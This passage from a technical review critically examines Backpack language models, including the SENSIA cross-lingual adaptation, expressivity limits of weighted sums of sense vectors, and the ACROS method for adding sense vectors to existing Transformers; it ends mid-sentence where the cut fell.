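The way the researchers scored the answers is a more serious problem. A program scores each answer by the probability the model gives it, and can adjust the score for the answer's length and for its probability without the question. Cruz and colleagues tried 121 combinations of these adjustments and chose the settings that gave SENSIA the highest accuracy. They then used the same settings for the finetuned and dense-aligned models, which might have done better with their own. They say they ran the search on XCOPA's validation questions, but this doesn't explain how they chose separate settings for the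 other two benchmarks.

Another of their experiments suggests how much these settings matter. They compared models of different sizes in Indonesian and Swahili using fixed scoring settings. The smallest model scored 2.8 points lower on average than SENSIA did on the same six tests in the main experiment. The two appear to be the same model, because their Indonesian perplexity is identical, at 10.58. If so, the choice of settings alone changes the average score by almost as much as SENSIA's reported gain over finetuning.

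One of the ablations, in which the researchers remove part of the method and retrain, supports the same conclusion. A model trained without the alignment phase scored 45.3 per cent on XStoryCloze in Indonesian. Random guessing would almost never produce a score that low on 1,511 questions. Something must have biased the model towards wrong answers, and scoring settings that the researchers had tuned for a different model could do that.

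The comparison with dense alignment also doesn't isolate the sense vectors. SENSIA has a different architecture, an extra loss and a three-phase schedule, any of which could help. Dropping only the sense loss is a fairer test. This lowered average accuracy in Indonesian by 2.5 points, which is less than two standard errors, and raised perplexity by 29 per cent, from 10.58 to 13.64. That increase isn't small, though Cruz and colleagues call fluency "relatively intact" without the sense loss. Dropping only the context loss lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and raised perplexity to 13.83. Both losses seem to help prediction, and the sense loss may not help more than the context loss.

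### Does SENSIA save data?

SENSIA used between 246 and 509 megabytes of target-language text, while each Goldfish model used a gigabyte. Cruz and colleagues therefore say that SENSIA needs two to four times less data for comparable accuracy.

SENSIA's data savings matter if plain text in the target language is scarce. But every SENSIA sentence also needs an English translation, which is usually harder to find than more text in the same language. The method also needs an English Backpack already trained on a large amount of web text, and a separate multilingual model to filter the sentence pairs. When both models score only a few points above chance, similar scores don't show that they are equally good at the language.

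Cruz and colleagues also tested SENSIA in Indonesian and Swahili with only 100,000 sentence pairs per language instead of two million. Average accuracy across six tests fell by 2.9 points, which they describe as degrading gracefully. But the models trained on the full amount averaged only 3.6 points above chance, and those trained on the smaller amount averaged 0.6 points above it, well within the margin of error. By these benchmarks, the low-data models can't do the tasks. They may still write fluent text, but the paper doesn't report their perplexity.

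Larger models did better, as far as these tests can measure. With the scoring settings fixed, average accuracy over the same six tests rose from 42.4 per cent with the small contextualization network to 43.6 with the medium one and 44.6 with the large one. Guessing would score 41.7. The 2.2-point gain from small to large is less than the 2.8-point difference that the choice of scoring settings seems to make. Perplexity fell by 23 per cent in Indonesian but only 2 per cent in Swahili.

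### Do the English senses survive?

Cruz and colleagues argue that SENSIA carries English meanings over to the new language instead of just matching words. They tested this by comparing how the sense vectors are arranged in the two languages, using pairs of translated words from the FLORES-200 sentences. As a control, they adapted the same English Backpack with the language-modelling loss alone.

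One test compares how a word's senses are arranged in English and in another language. A word's 16 sense vectors form 120 pairs. The researchers compute the cosine of each pair for an English word and for its translation, then calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists. A high correlation means that senses close together in English are also close together in the other language, even if the vectors themselves have moved.

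The other test covers the whole vocabulary. For each word, the program takes the weighted sum of its sense vectors. It then finds the single rotation that best aligns the target-language vectors with the English ones, and measures the average cosine similarity between translations after this rotation.

| Language | Within words: SENSIA | Within words: control | Across words: SENSIA | Across words: control |
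|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Indonesian | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Swahili | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

SENSIA scored higher than the control on both tests in every language, so the alignment losses bring the two arrangements closer. But the absolute scores are too low to support the claim that the English structure is "largely preserved". Within words, the control's correlation is about two thirds as high as SENSIA's.

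Some of the correlation may have nothing to do with translation. A sense index tends to have a similar role across words, so even unrelated words might have similar patterns of cosines. Comparing mismatched pairs, such as "river" with the Turkish word for "bread", would show how much of the correlation depends on meaning.

The rotation test has a similar weakness. A rotation of vectors with 768 numbers has almost 295,000 adjustable values, and the researchers appear to have measured the fit on the same 10,000 word pairs they used to find it. With that much freedom, even random vectors partly line up. For 10,000 pairs of unrelated vectors that point evenly in all directions, the expected average cosine after the best rotation is about (8/3π) × √(768/10,000), or 0.24, which is close to the control's scores of 0.26 to 0.33. The difference between SENSIA and the control is still meaningful because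 both have the same freedom, but a cosine of 0.4 is less impressive than it looks. Fitting the rotation on half of the pairs and testing it on the other half would solve the problem.

Neither test measures whether the English words kept their original senses. Comparing the English sense vectors before and after the adaptation would have shown this directly.

### Tokenization

Cruz and colleagues suggest that Indonesian aligns better with English than Turkish does because Turkish builds long words by adding endings, which an English vocabulary splits into many pieces. But Swahili also builds words from many parts, and its score across words was almost as high as Indonesian's. The amount of training text explains the order at least as well. Indonesian had 149 million tokens and Swahili had 135 million, while Turkish had 98 million and Estonian had 83 million.

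Cruz and colleagues also adapted the English Backpack to Chinese without changing its vocabulary, which breaks Chinese text into long sequences of fragments. The model scored 48.0 per cent on XCOPA, 50.7 on XStoryCloze and 26.1 on Belebele, all consistent with guessing. The Chinese Goldfish model scored 54.2, 49.4 and 31.4 on the same tests. Cruz and colleagues treat this as a stress test and say that SENSIA doesn't currently support languages in non-Latin scripts.

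Sun and Hewitt's models show that Backpacks can work in Chinese. When each character is a token, its sense vectors can encode a meaning, and people can find and edit some of that meaning. A fragment of a character has no meaning to encode. The choice of vocabulary therefore matters more for a Backpack than for an ordinary Transformer, because it determines which units have sense vectors. A vocabulary built from Turkish or Estonian text would keep more words whole, but no one appears to have trained a Backpack with one.

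## Can a weighted sum of senses express everything a Transformer can?

Hewitt and colleagues ask whether Backpacks are as expressive as Transformers and answer "We don't know." One model is more expressive than another if it can represent more ways of turning prefixes into predictions, whether or not it learns them in training. Backpacks might be less expressive because the contextualization network, however much it computes from a prefix, can affect the prediction only by setting weights on vectors that don't depend on the prefix.

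### The basis argument

Hewitt and colleagues argue that a weighted sum may be enough. If at least d sense vectors are linearly independent, they say, a sufficiently complex contextualization network could use them as a basis, a set of vectors whose weighted sums can produce every vector with the same number of entries. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a basis for pairs of numbers, and 3 times the first minus 2 times the second gives (3, −2). With a basis of 768 sense vectors, the network could produce any final vector that an ordinary Transformer could, and so make the same prediction.

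The Small Backpack has 804,112 sense vectors, which almost certainly include 768 linearly independent ones. But a prediction can use only the sense vectors of tokens in the prefix. Each token has 16, so the prefix must contain at least 48 different tokens to supply a basis for the 768-dimensional space.

The weights are a bigger problem. Producing (3, −2) took weights of 3 and −2, but in the 2023 models every weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights for each sense index sum to 1 over the prefix. The basis argument therefore doesn't cover the models Hewitt and colleagues trained, and they don't work out which outputs those weights allow. The derivation below is original to this report.

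### Which outputs can the weights reach?

In the two-token prefix "not good", the sense 1 vectors of "not" and "good" can be pictured as two points on a sheet of paper. Their weights are non-negative and add up to one, so their weighted sum lies on the straight line between the points. Equal weights put it halfway, and more weight on "good" moves it towards "good". No choice of weights can move it off the line or past either end.

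Sense 2 gives another line. The model adds a point on one line to a point on the other, and the possible totals fill a parallelogram. If the sense 1 vectors are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the sense 2 vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 3), the parallelogram has corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (5, 3) and (1, 3). The network can produce any point inside the parallelogram but can't produce a point outside it.

A third token turns each line into a triangle. In general, the weighted averages of a set of points form its convex hull, which *Assessing the Memory Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses to describe everything an attention mechanism could produce from given word vectors. A Backpack has one hull for each sense index, and its output is the sum of one point from each:

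o_i ∈ H_1 + … + H_k, where H_ℓ is the convex hull of C(x_1)_ℓ, …, C(x_i)_ℓ

The dimension of this set is the number of independent directions in which the output can move. With n tokens, each sense index has n weights, but n − 1 of them determine the last, so each hull has at most n − 1 dimensions. The sum of k hulls therefore has at most k(n − 1) dimensions. Here n counts only distinct tokens, because a repeated token has the same sense vectors each time.

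After "not good", the Small Backpack's output can therefore vary in at most 16 of 768 dimensions. To vary in all 768, it needs 16(n − 1) ≥ 768, which means at least 49 different tokens, or roughly three or four English sentences. Even then, the output can reach only a limited region of the space.

Strictly, a weighted sum of senses cannot express everything a Transformer can, at least in the 2023 design. When a Backpack has read only one token, its weights cannot change the prediction, and repeating that token doesn't help. It makes the same prediction after reading "ha" a hundred times as after reading it once, because the weights on each sense's 100 identical vectors still add up to one. A Transformer that knows the position of each token can make a different prediction each time. This example has little practical importance, though, since adding one different token to the prefix can let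 the output vary in up to 16 directions.

These limits depend heavily on k, the number of sense vectors per token. The 2023 experiment that varied k used Backpacks with vectors of 640 numbers. With k = 64, the output could have full dimension after 11 different tokens. With k = 1, it would need 641, more than the 512 tokens the model can read. The k = 1 model predicted much worse, which fits the derivation but doesn't confirm it, because a single sense vector has other drawbacks.

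The closest published argument is in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, which attributes the poor predictions of converted Backpacks to a similar restriction and describes this explanation as "not a formal impossibility result". The paper's formula has a single set of weights that add up to one across the sense vectors, whereas the 2023 models have a separate set for each sense index.

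### How much does the limit matter?

The output of each attention head in an ordinary Transformer is also confined to a convex hull. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) points out that a head can pull vectors towards their average but can never spread them further apart. *Settling* (2026) warns against applying this limit to whole Transformers, because later non-linear layers, which a Backpack lacks, can move a point outside the hull.

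Transformers have limits at the output too. The true log-probabilities of every token can be arranged in a table with one row for each possible context. The table's rank is its largest number of linearly independent rows. A theorem in *Sigsoftmax* (2018) states that if the rank is greater than d + 1, a model that computes its logits from d numbers must get at least one context wrong, however it computes those numbers. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this limit the softmax bottleneck and improved on the best results of the time with a more expressive output. The limit applies equally to a Backpack and a Transformer with the same d.

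GPT-2 also normalises its final vector, which fixes the vector's average and spread and leaves 766 dimensions. Its outputs are bounded too, but only a Backpack's limits depend on which tokens are in the prefix.

A small set of possible outputs isn't necessarily a problem, because the model needs only one output for each prefix, and training adjusts the sense vectors so that the set includes useful outputs. But the same vectors have to serve many prefixes. There are about 2.5 billion possible two-token prefixes, and each might need a different prediction. Many of these predictions are probably similar, so good prediction may not need the whole space.

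The Small Backpack matches its Transformer's perplexity on ordinary web text, so the limit isn't severe there, although the Backpack needed extra parameters to do this. If the limit noticeably hurts performance, Backpacks should do worst relative to Transformers in the first few dozen tokens of a text. Hewitt and colleagues report only averages over whole sequences, so we can't check this from their results. The Backpacks' lower scores on BLiMP, whose sentences are short, and better scores on LAMBADA's longer passages are what we would expect from the derivation, but they could have other explanations.

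### Negation

Hewitt and colleagues say they often hear the objection that adding up sense vectors can't handle negation. In "The film was not good", "good" should make "great" less likely later, but the model can't subtract a sense vector that favours "great". *Beyond Similarity* (2026) proves that a single softmax attention head has the same problem, since no setting of its queries and keys makes it subtract one token's value from another's for every input.

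Hewitt and colleagues reply that the network can recognise the negation and redistribute the weights, as long as the necessary building blocks exist in the prefix. The following invented scores and weights show how this could work after "not good":

| | "great" | "bad" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", sense 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| "good", sense 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| "not", sense 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "good", sense 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
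| Logit | 0.3 | 2.8 | |

"Bad" is about 12 times as likely as "great". The network has moved most of the sense 1 weight away from "good" and put most of the sense 2 weight on it. If it swapped the two weights within each sense index, "great" would be about 4.5 times as likely as "bad", so the same four vectors can produce either ranking.

This works because sense 2 of "good" already favours "bad". That is plausible for a real model, since the two words often appear together. Without such a sense vector, the network would have less to work with. The largest possible gap between the logits of "bad" and "great" comes from putting all the weight for each sense index on the token that most favours "bad" over "great":

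largest gap = Σ_ℓ max_j (score for "bad" − score for "great")

The largest gap here is 1 + 2 = 3, so "bad" can be at most about 20 times as likely as "great". If "not" and sense 2 of "good" gave both words a score of zero, the largest gap would be zero, and no contextualization network could make "bad" the more likely word, even if it detected the negation perfectly.

With 16 sense vectors for each token, a real prefix will usually contain some that favour each word of a pair such as "bad" and "great". Making the right word score higher than all 50,256 others is harder, because the weights that raise "bad" relative to "great" also change every other logit. Hewitt and colleagues don't test negation, so their reply shows that a Backpack could handle it, but not that the one they trained does.

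### Facts that depend on several words

Transformers can recall some facts by adding up separate contributions to the logits. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how ordinary Transformers, mainly one with 2.8 billion parameters, complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads raise the logits of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others raise those of countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". Both kinds of head raise the logit of "Italy", and their contributions add up. Most of the model components involved couldn't produce the answer alone. The study included only facts that the model could already recall, so it doesn't show that every fact works this way.

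A Backpack could add up the same clues from "Colosseum" and "country". But the parts that a Transformer adds up already combine information from several words. Chughtai and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a Transformer's early feed-forward networks look up facts about a subject and store them at its last token. In "Michael Jordan", the vector at "Jordan" can therefore reflect both names. A Backpack uses the same sense vectors for "Jordan" in that name as in a sentence about the country.

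A sum has the most trouble with facts that no single word suggests. Suppose that Anna Reed and Mark Stone play tennis, while Anna Stone and Mark Reed play golf. With fixed weights, as in CBOW, a sum can't get all four right. Each name adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to the score for tennis over golf. The scores for the two tennis players must add up to more than zero, and those for the two golfers to less than zero. But both totals contain the same four names, so they must be equal.

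This is a version of exclusive or, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) prove in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* that no weighted average of the two inputs can compute it. A Backpack with k = 1 can't compute it either when the prefix contains only the two inputs. If the correct output for both "A A" and "B B" is "no", the vectors of A and B must each favour "no", so any average of them also favours "no".

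Two sense vectors per token are enough for a Backpack to answer whether two tokens differ. Suppose that sense 1 of A favours "yes" by 3 and sense 2 favours "no" by 4, while sense 1 of B favours "no" by 4 and sense 2 favours "yes" by 3. After "A A" or "B B", the total favours "no" by 1. After "A B", the network can take sense 1 from A and sense 2 from B, so the total favours "yes" by almost 6. The sense vectors only have to make both answers possible, because the network computes whether the tokens differ.

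The athletes could work in the same way. If one sense vector of "sport" raises the probability of tennis and another raises that of golf, the network can set their weights according to the athlete's full name. But each athlete's sport is then stored in the network, where nobody can edit it by changing a sense vector. Changing a sense vector of "Anna" to correct Anna Reed's sport could also affect Anna Stone. A Backpack can therefore express facts of this kind only with less of the control that sense vectors are meant to provide.

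The necessary sense vectors are more likely to be missing when there are thousands of possible answers. For example, the author of *It* is Stephen King, but "It" is one of the most common words in English, and a sense vector that strongly favoured "Stephen" would worsen predictions almost everywhere else. The sense vectors of "author" could favour writers' names in general, but 16 vectors would have to distinguish between thousands of names.

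The more directions the output can move in, the larger the gaps it can create between words' scores. As a simplified example, suppose that the output could move in only two directions and that the embeddings of a thousand names were evenly spaced around a circle. Any name would score highest if the output pointed towards it. But if that score were 15, about as large as those reported for sense 10 of "nurse" and "developer", it would be only 0.0003 higher than the scores of the neighbouring names, and the model would give them all nearly equal probabilities.

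A rare word's sense vectors can store an answer more easily because they have fewer other uses. Training can also adapt the sense vectors of common words to a combination that occurs often. It had to do this constantly for the Chinese models, because characters such as "sand" appear in words with unrelated meanings, but the models still predicted text about as well as similar Transformers. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* identifies idioms as especially hard to interpret through their characters, and suggests that more sense vectors, a larger contextualization network and more data could help. These results do not show how Backpacks handle rare facts about combinations of common words.

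### Changing the network or the weights

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that other networks could compute the weights, such as an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, or S4, a newer type of sequence model. A Backpack built on S4 could then be compared with an ordinary S4 model, as they compared their Backpacks with Transformers. A different network might choose better weights, but it couldn't expand the range of possible outputs if the weights for each sense index still had to add up to one.

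Allowing negative weights would let a weighted sum express more. *ZeroS* (2026) proves that an attention head can reach strictly more deviations from the average of its values if it subtracts the same amount from every weight so that the weights add up to zero. In the two-token picture, negative weights let the output go past the ends of the line.

Richter and Wattenhofer tested a similar change in small Transformers trained on artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to use a single output vector to report the position of the smallest, first or largest number in a list of 128, depending on the list. The versions with softmax attention didn't learn all three cases, while a version with normalised weights, which can be negative, did in some settings. More attention heads helped the softmax versions, but they still did worse. Attention heads correspond to sense indices in a Backpack, so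 this is indirect evidence that a larger k would loosen the restriction.

Negative weights also improved the Backpacks that Skianis and colleagues trained, but a sense vector then no longer always contributes in the same direction. If the weights must still add up to a fixed total, allowing negative ones doesn't add any dimensions, because the output stays on the same line, extended at both ends.

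The general definition of a Backpack allows a less drastic change, because it requires the weights to be non-negative but not to add up to one. If the weights didn't have to add up to one, the output could move in up to kn directions instead of k(n − 1), and the network could switch off a sense index completely. The sense vectors would keep their fixed directions. Training might become less stable, since the sum could grow with the length of the prefix.

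## Can an existing language model be given sense vectors?

A Backpack normally has to be trained as one from the start, and nobody appears to have trained one with more than about a billion parameters. The strongest language models are ordinary Transformers, which were expensive to train. If people could add sense vectors to a finished Transformer, they could read and edit the models they already use.

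In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (May 2026), Cruz and Aji tested two ways of giving an existing Transformer sense vectors. Replacing the model's output with a weighted sum of sense vectors ruined its predictions. Adding a weighted sum to the existing output kept the predictions intact, but the sense vectors then contributed only a small part of each prediction.

### Replacing the output

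Cruz and Aji started from SmolLM2-360M, an English Transformer with 360 million parameters. They added a network that computes sense vectors from the token embeddings, and a layer that computes contextualization weights from the Transformer's final vectors. The weighted sum of sense vectors then replaced those final vectors in computing the logits.

The new parts start out untrained, so a converted Backpack needs further training. Cruz and Aji trained one version with ordinary next-token prediction. They trained a second with distillation, in which a model also learns to imitate the probabilities of an already trained model, here the original SmolLM2. For the third, they used distillation but froze the original network and the output embeddings, so that only the parts related to the sense vectors could change.

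They measured perplexity on single English sentences from FLORES, and factual recall on LAMA, a set of facts with a missing word:

| Model | Perplexity | Facts right on first guess (%) | Facts right within five guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SmolLM2 | 25.1 | 31.55 | 52.5 |
| Converted, continued training | 356.9 | 6.95 | 14.6 |
| Converted, distillation | 196.3 | 4.20 | 13.5 |
| Converted, distillation, frozen network, 32 sense vectors per token | 236.9 | 12.45 | 26.6 |
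| Converted, distillation, frozen network, 8 sense vectors per token | 826.0 | 5.20 | 14.0 |

Even the lowest of these perplexities is almost eight times the original model's. The average cosine between the sense vectors was slightly negative in the three versions for which Cruz and Aji report it, so the vectors had not collapsed into copies of one another. The version with the lowest perplexity had the worst factual recall. Freezing the network preserved about three times as much recall, but still less than half of the original's.

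Cruz and Aji conclude from the frozen versions that the output architecture is at fault, not the training. Freezing rules out the possibility that further training damaged the original network, but it also prevents the network from adapting to the Backpack architecture. SmolLM2's layers were trained to produce a vector that scores well against the right next token. In a Backpack, they have to determine how much weight each earlier token's sense vectors should get. In the frozen versions, a newly added layer has to extract these weights from final vectors made for another purpose.

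The unfrozen versions could adapt, so the length of their training matters more in explaining why they failed. Cruz and Aji give no token counts for the conversions. They list 127 GPU-hours for the frozen version with 32 sense vectors and 130 for their second method, which used about 10.5 billion tokens, so the two were probably trained on similar amounts of text. They list no computing time for the unfrozen versions.

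That amount of text is enough to train a far better Backpack from scratch. Skianis and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter Backpack on 13.1 billion tokens, and its perplexity was 14 per cent higher than that of a Transformer of the same size. The frozen conversion's perplexity was more than nine times that of the original model. The two comparisons use different test texts and Transformers, but those differences are too small to explain such a gap. Converting a model seems to be much harder than training a Backpack, at least with the methods tried so far.

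### The argument from singular values

Cruz and Aji give a geometric explanation for the failure. They describe the converted Backpack's output at each position as a weighted average of K vectors, where K is the number of sense vectors per token, and argue that K vectors can't contain all the information the original model uses to predict.

To estimate how much of its vector space SmolLM2 uses, they collected 10,000 of the model's final vectors, each a list of 960 numbers. A singular value decomposition finds the directions that capture the most variance among them. The best 8 directions captured 71.2 per cent of the variance, the best 32 captured 84.9 per cent and the best 64 captured 88.3 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent took 287 directions, and reaching 99 per cent took 697.

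These figures are for a fixed set of directions that has to be used at all 10,000 positions. But Hewitt and colleagues' model adds up the sense vectors of every token read so far, so the vectors it combines change with the prefix.

For example, three prefixes might need the final vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). No single direction captures more than half of the variance among these vectors, but a Backpack with one sense vector per token could produce all three exactly if each prefix were a different single token with the right sense vector. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that sense vectors depend on the input and could span a larger space, so they don't present the argument as a proof.

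The 2023 Small Backpack is a practical counterexample to any general version of the argument. It has only 16 sense vectors per token and an output of 768 numbers, but it matches the perplexity of the Transformer that computes its weights. It only has to predict the next token, not reproduce another model's final vectors, and training can adapt the sense vectors, the weights and the output embeddings to one another.

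Variance is also an imperfect measure of how much a direction matters for prediction. The final vectors could vary a lot in a direction that has little effect on the probabilities and hardly at all in one that separates "he" from "she". Cruz and Aji could have tested this without training anything, by reducing SmolLM2's final vectors to their best 32 directions and measuring the perplexity.

Part of the failure may be explained by a limit that does apply to Backpacks, which is that their output can vary in fewer dimensions when the prefix has few different tokens. If the converted Backpacks weight each sense index separately, as the 2023 models do, a version with 32 sense vectors needs at least 31 different tokens before its output can vary in all 960 dimensions, and a version with 8 needs at least 121. Most FLORES sentences are too short to reach either number, so this test measures Backpacks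 on short inputs, where their output is most restricted.

Both explanations predict that 8 sense vectors should do worse than 32. If the problem is that the prefix has too few different tokens, the converted Backpack should catch up with the original as the text gets longer, but if 32 directions are too few everywhere, the gap should remain. Cruz and Aji report only averages, so their results don't show whether the gap closes.

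A comparison with their earlier work with Adelani also suggests that conversion is the main problem. Cruz and colleagues adapted a Backpack trained from scratch, with 16 sense vectors per token, to four other languages. Its reported losses on FLORES in those languages correspond to perplexities of about 17 to 27. When Cruz and Aji adapted the frozen conversion in a similar way with the same sentence pairs, its average perplexity was 79.3. The two models tokenize text differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the model trained as a Backpack did much better with half as many sense vectors.

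### Adding to the output instead

The second method is called ACROS, for Architecture-agnostic Residual Induction of Sense Representations. It keeps the Transformer's final vector and adds a weighted sum of sense vectors to it:

M_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

H_i = B_i + g M_i

logits = EᵀH_i

M_i is the same sum that a Backpack computes, with the same kind of weights. B_i is the ordinary final vector of the frozen Transformer at position i. The gate g is a trained number that controls how much of M_i the model adds, and it's the same for every token, position and sense index.

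For SmolLM2, Cruz and Aji used 32 sense vectors per token. This added 131 million parameters to the original 362 million, nearly all of them in the network that computes the sense vectors. They trained only the new parts, with a loss that has three components:

L = 0.5 L_next + 0.5 τ² L_imitate + 0.005 L_div

L_next is the usual next-token loss. L_imitate is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new ones, computed after dividing both sets of logits by a temperature τ of 2 so that less likely tokens count for more. L_div is the average squared cosine between pairs of a token's sense vectors. This penalty on similar vectors adds little to the total loss. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, it would add only 0.00125.

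The gate starts at zero, so the model's predictions are initially identical to SmolLM2's. At this point, changing a sense vector does not affect the predictions, and the imitation loss is already at its minimum. Only the next-token loss can open the gate, and it does so if adding some of M_i would improve a prediction. Once the gate is open, the prediction losses begin to train the sense vectors as well.

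As a result, the sense vectors in ACROS learn corrections that improve an already trained model, and the imitation loss keeps those corrections small. A Backpack, by contrast, can raise the probability of "fiction" after "science" only through its sense vectors. SmolLM2 presumably predicts "fiction" well enough without them.

### How much do the added senses contribute?

With ACROS, SmolLM2's perplexity was 25.09, compared with 25.1 before. The model recalled 31.75 per cent of the facts on its first guess, compared with 31.55. Cruz and Aji present these scores as a success, and they contrast sharply with those of the converted models. But a model whose gate had stayed at zero would have done equally well, so the scores don't show whether the sense vectors do anything useful.

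The trained gate was −0.051. Cruz and Aji also report a "contribution ratio" of 1.7 per cent, which is presumably the size of the added part relative to the original vector. Almost all of each prediction therefore still comes from the original Transformer.

In a Backpack, a sense vector makes its highest-scoring tokens more likely, but in this ACROS model the gate is negative and reverses every score, so those tokens become less likely. Each sense vector still shifts predictions in a consistent direction, because the gate is the same everywhere and the weights are never negative. But a list of the words closest to a sense vector, such as "news" and "newspaper" for one sense of "article", shows which words the vector resembles, not which words it makes more likely.

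The sense vectors encode some information about words. On the word pairs of WordSim-353, the best sense index had a correlation of 0.487 with people's ratings, compared with 0.139 for the frozen conversion. The best sense of the 2023 Backpack had a correlation of 0.749 on the same set, although that model was smaller.

### Matching words to definitions

Cruz and Aji next tested whether the sense vectors help identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. For each of 7,253 words in context, the program chose among definitions from WordNet, a dictionary database. It represented the word in its sentence by 32 numbers, one for each sense index, and represented each definition the same way. It then picked the definition whose numbers had the highest cosine similarity to the word's.

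| Method | Score (F1) |
|---|---|
| Best supervised system listed | 79.0 |
| Always choosing WordNet's first sense | 65.2 |
| ACROS | 64.95 |
| SmolLM2's ordinary final vectors | 63.75 |
| SmolLM2, choosing the most probable definition | 56.24 |

F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of all questions it answers correctly. ACROS answered every question, so its F1 score is the percentage it got right. It used no labelled examples of word senses.

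The fairest comparison is with SmolLM2's own final vectors, because it uses the same matching procedure. ACROS was only 1.2 points better. Cruz and Aji report a p-value of about one in a billion for this difference. With such a small margin, that p-value implies that the two methods nearly always succeeded or failed on the same words, and that exactly one of them was right on only about 200 of the 7,253. Cruz and Aji accept that the original model already contains the information, but argue that ACROS makes it easier to access.

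Another doubt comes from the first-sense heuristic, which always chooses the sense WordNet lists first, usually the most common one. It is a strong baseline, scoring 65.2. Cruz and Aji tested five ACROS models, with different Transformers and numbers of sense vectors, and all of them scored slightly lower, between 64.2 and 65.0. We would expect such scores if the method mostly picked the first definition, perhaps because many cosines were nearly tied. Scoring only the words whose correct sense isn't listed first would show whether it does, but Cruz and Aji don't report those scores.

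### Steering towards a substitute

Editing a sense vector works the same way in ACROS as in a Backpack. Multiplying one sense vector by a factor b changes H_i by g(b − 1) times the vector's weighted contribution, so the new logits can be computed directly.

To test such edits, Cruz and Aji used CoInCo, a dataset in which people suggested replacements for words in sentences. For "The reporter filed the article before noon", the suggestions include "story", "piece" and "report". They give the model the sentence, followed by a prompt for a substitute for "article". They then multiply one sense vector of "article" by 1.2 and check whether the suggested words become more likely overall, weighting each by how many people proposed it.

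One method chose the sense vector using the human suggestions themselves, and it succeeded in all 5,161 cases. This was almost certain to happen, because a randomly chosen sense vector raised the total in 50.6 per cent of cases, and at least one of the 32 will nearly always raise it.

A more realistic selector had no access to the suggestions and worked from the words the model already ranked highest. It succeeded in 89.8 per cent of cases, so the choice of sense vector matters. But people's suggestions are often among the words a model already ranks highly. Anything that makes those words slightly more likely could therefore succeed, including a small increase in all the logits that uses no sense vectors. Cruz and Aji don't include that control.

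The effect was also very small. The logarithm of the substitutes' total probability rose by an average of 0.0011, which would raise a probability of 10 per cent to about 10.01 per cent. If the effect grew linearly with the multiplier, doubling the probability would take a multiplier of roughly 125. The largest multiplier Cruz and Aji report is 1.2, so nobody knows whether a useful change is possible without disturbing the rest of the prediction.

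Cruz and Aji describe sense edits as more surgical than edits to SmolLM2's ordinary final vectors. They compared sense edits with raising or lowering any one of the 960 numbers in the final vector by a limited amount. The best such change had 6.2 times the effect of the best sense edit, but 31 times the KL divergence from the original predictions.

That comparison depends on the size of the edits. For changes this small, the effect grows in proportion to the edit, while the KL divergence grows with its square. Making a sense edit 6.2 times as strong would multiply its divergence by about 39. Edits to the final vector therefore disturb the model slightly less for the same effect, although there were also far more of them to choose from in this version of the test. Sense vectors may still be more convenient, because each belongs to a particular word and an editor can reuse it, but the figures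 don't show that they are more precise.

### Other languages, families and sizes

Cruz and Aji also used ACROS as a starting point for SENSIA, the method that adapts an English Backpack to other languages by aligning translated sentences. Average perplexity in Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish fell from 107.7 to 7.94. They scored the usual multiple-choice tests with a standard program, which avoids the earlier problem of scoring settings tuned to their own model. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

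| Test | Guessing | SmolLM2, not adapted | Frozen conversion, adapted | ACROS, adapted | Gemma 3 270M | Qwen2 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 50 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 55.8 | 54.8 | 53.2 |
| XStoryCloze | 50 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 51.9 |
| Belebele | 25 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 29.9 |

The adapted ACROS model scored clearly above chance on XCOPA (about 2,000 questions) and XStoryCloze (about 3,000), where it was level with or slightly ahead of Gemma and Qwen, two small multilingual models. On Belebele, it did no better than guessing.

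It is unclear how much of this progress depends on the sense vectors. SENSIA freezes them for the second half of the adaptation, so most of the learning in that half must happen in the original Transformer. Cruz and Aji don't include the obvious control, SmolLM2 finetuned on the same sentences without sense vectors, although they included an equivalent one in their earlier work with Adelani. They also don't report how well the adapted models still predict English.

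ACROS works with other kinds of Transformer. Using the same settings, Cruz and Aji added it to Pythia-410M and OPT-350M, which differ from SmolLM2 in how they encode position and normalise their vectors. Perplexity fell slightly in both, and the realistic selector succeeded in 81.3 per cent of the substitution cases with Pythia and 85.4 per cent with OPT.

The results were worse with a larger model, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2. The gate opened only to −0.018, the best correlation on WordSim-353 fell from 0.487 to 0.328, and the strongest steering effect fell by almost half. Cruz and Aji suspected that the sense vectors might be too alike, so they trained another version with ten times the penalty on similar vectors. The vectors became more distinct, but the word similarity and definition-matching scores didn't recover.

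They suggest instead that a better model benefits less from the added path, so training tends to open the gate less. This is consistent with how the loss works. If it's correct, ACROS will contribute less as the original model improves, unless the loss rewards an open gate. Cruz and Aji propose such a reward but haven't tested it, and they haven't tried a model above 2 billion parameters.

Adding the path takes a modest amount of computation. Training took 130 GPU-hours for the smaller SmolLM2 and 325 for the larger one. Processing a text takes 3 to 6 per cent longer on a GPU. The slowdown is greater when generating text because the current program, unlike ordinary Transformers, can't store its earlier computations for reuse.

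### What the added path gives up

In a Backpack, the sense vectors produce the whole prediction. In ACROS, the logits have two parts:

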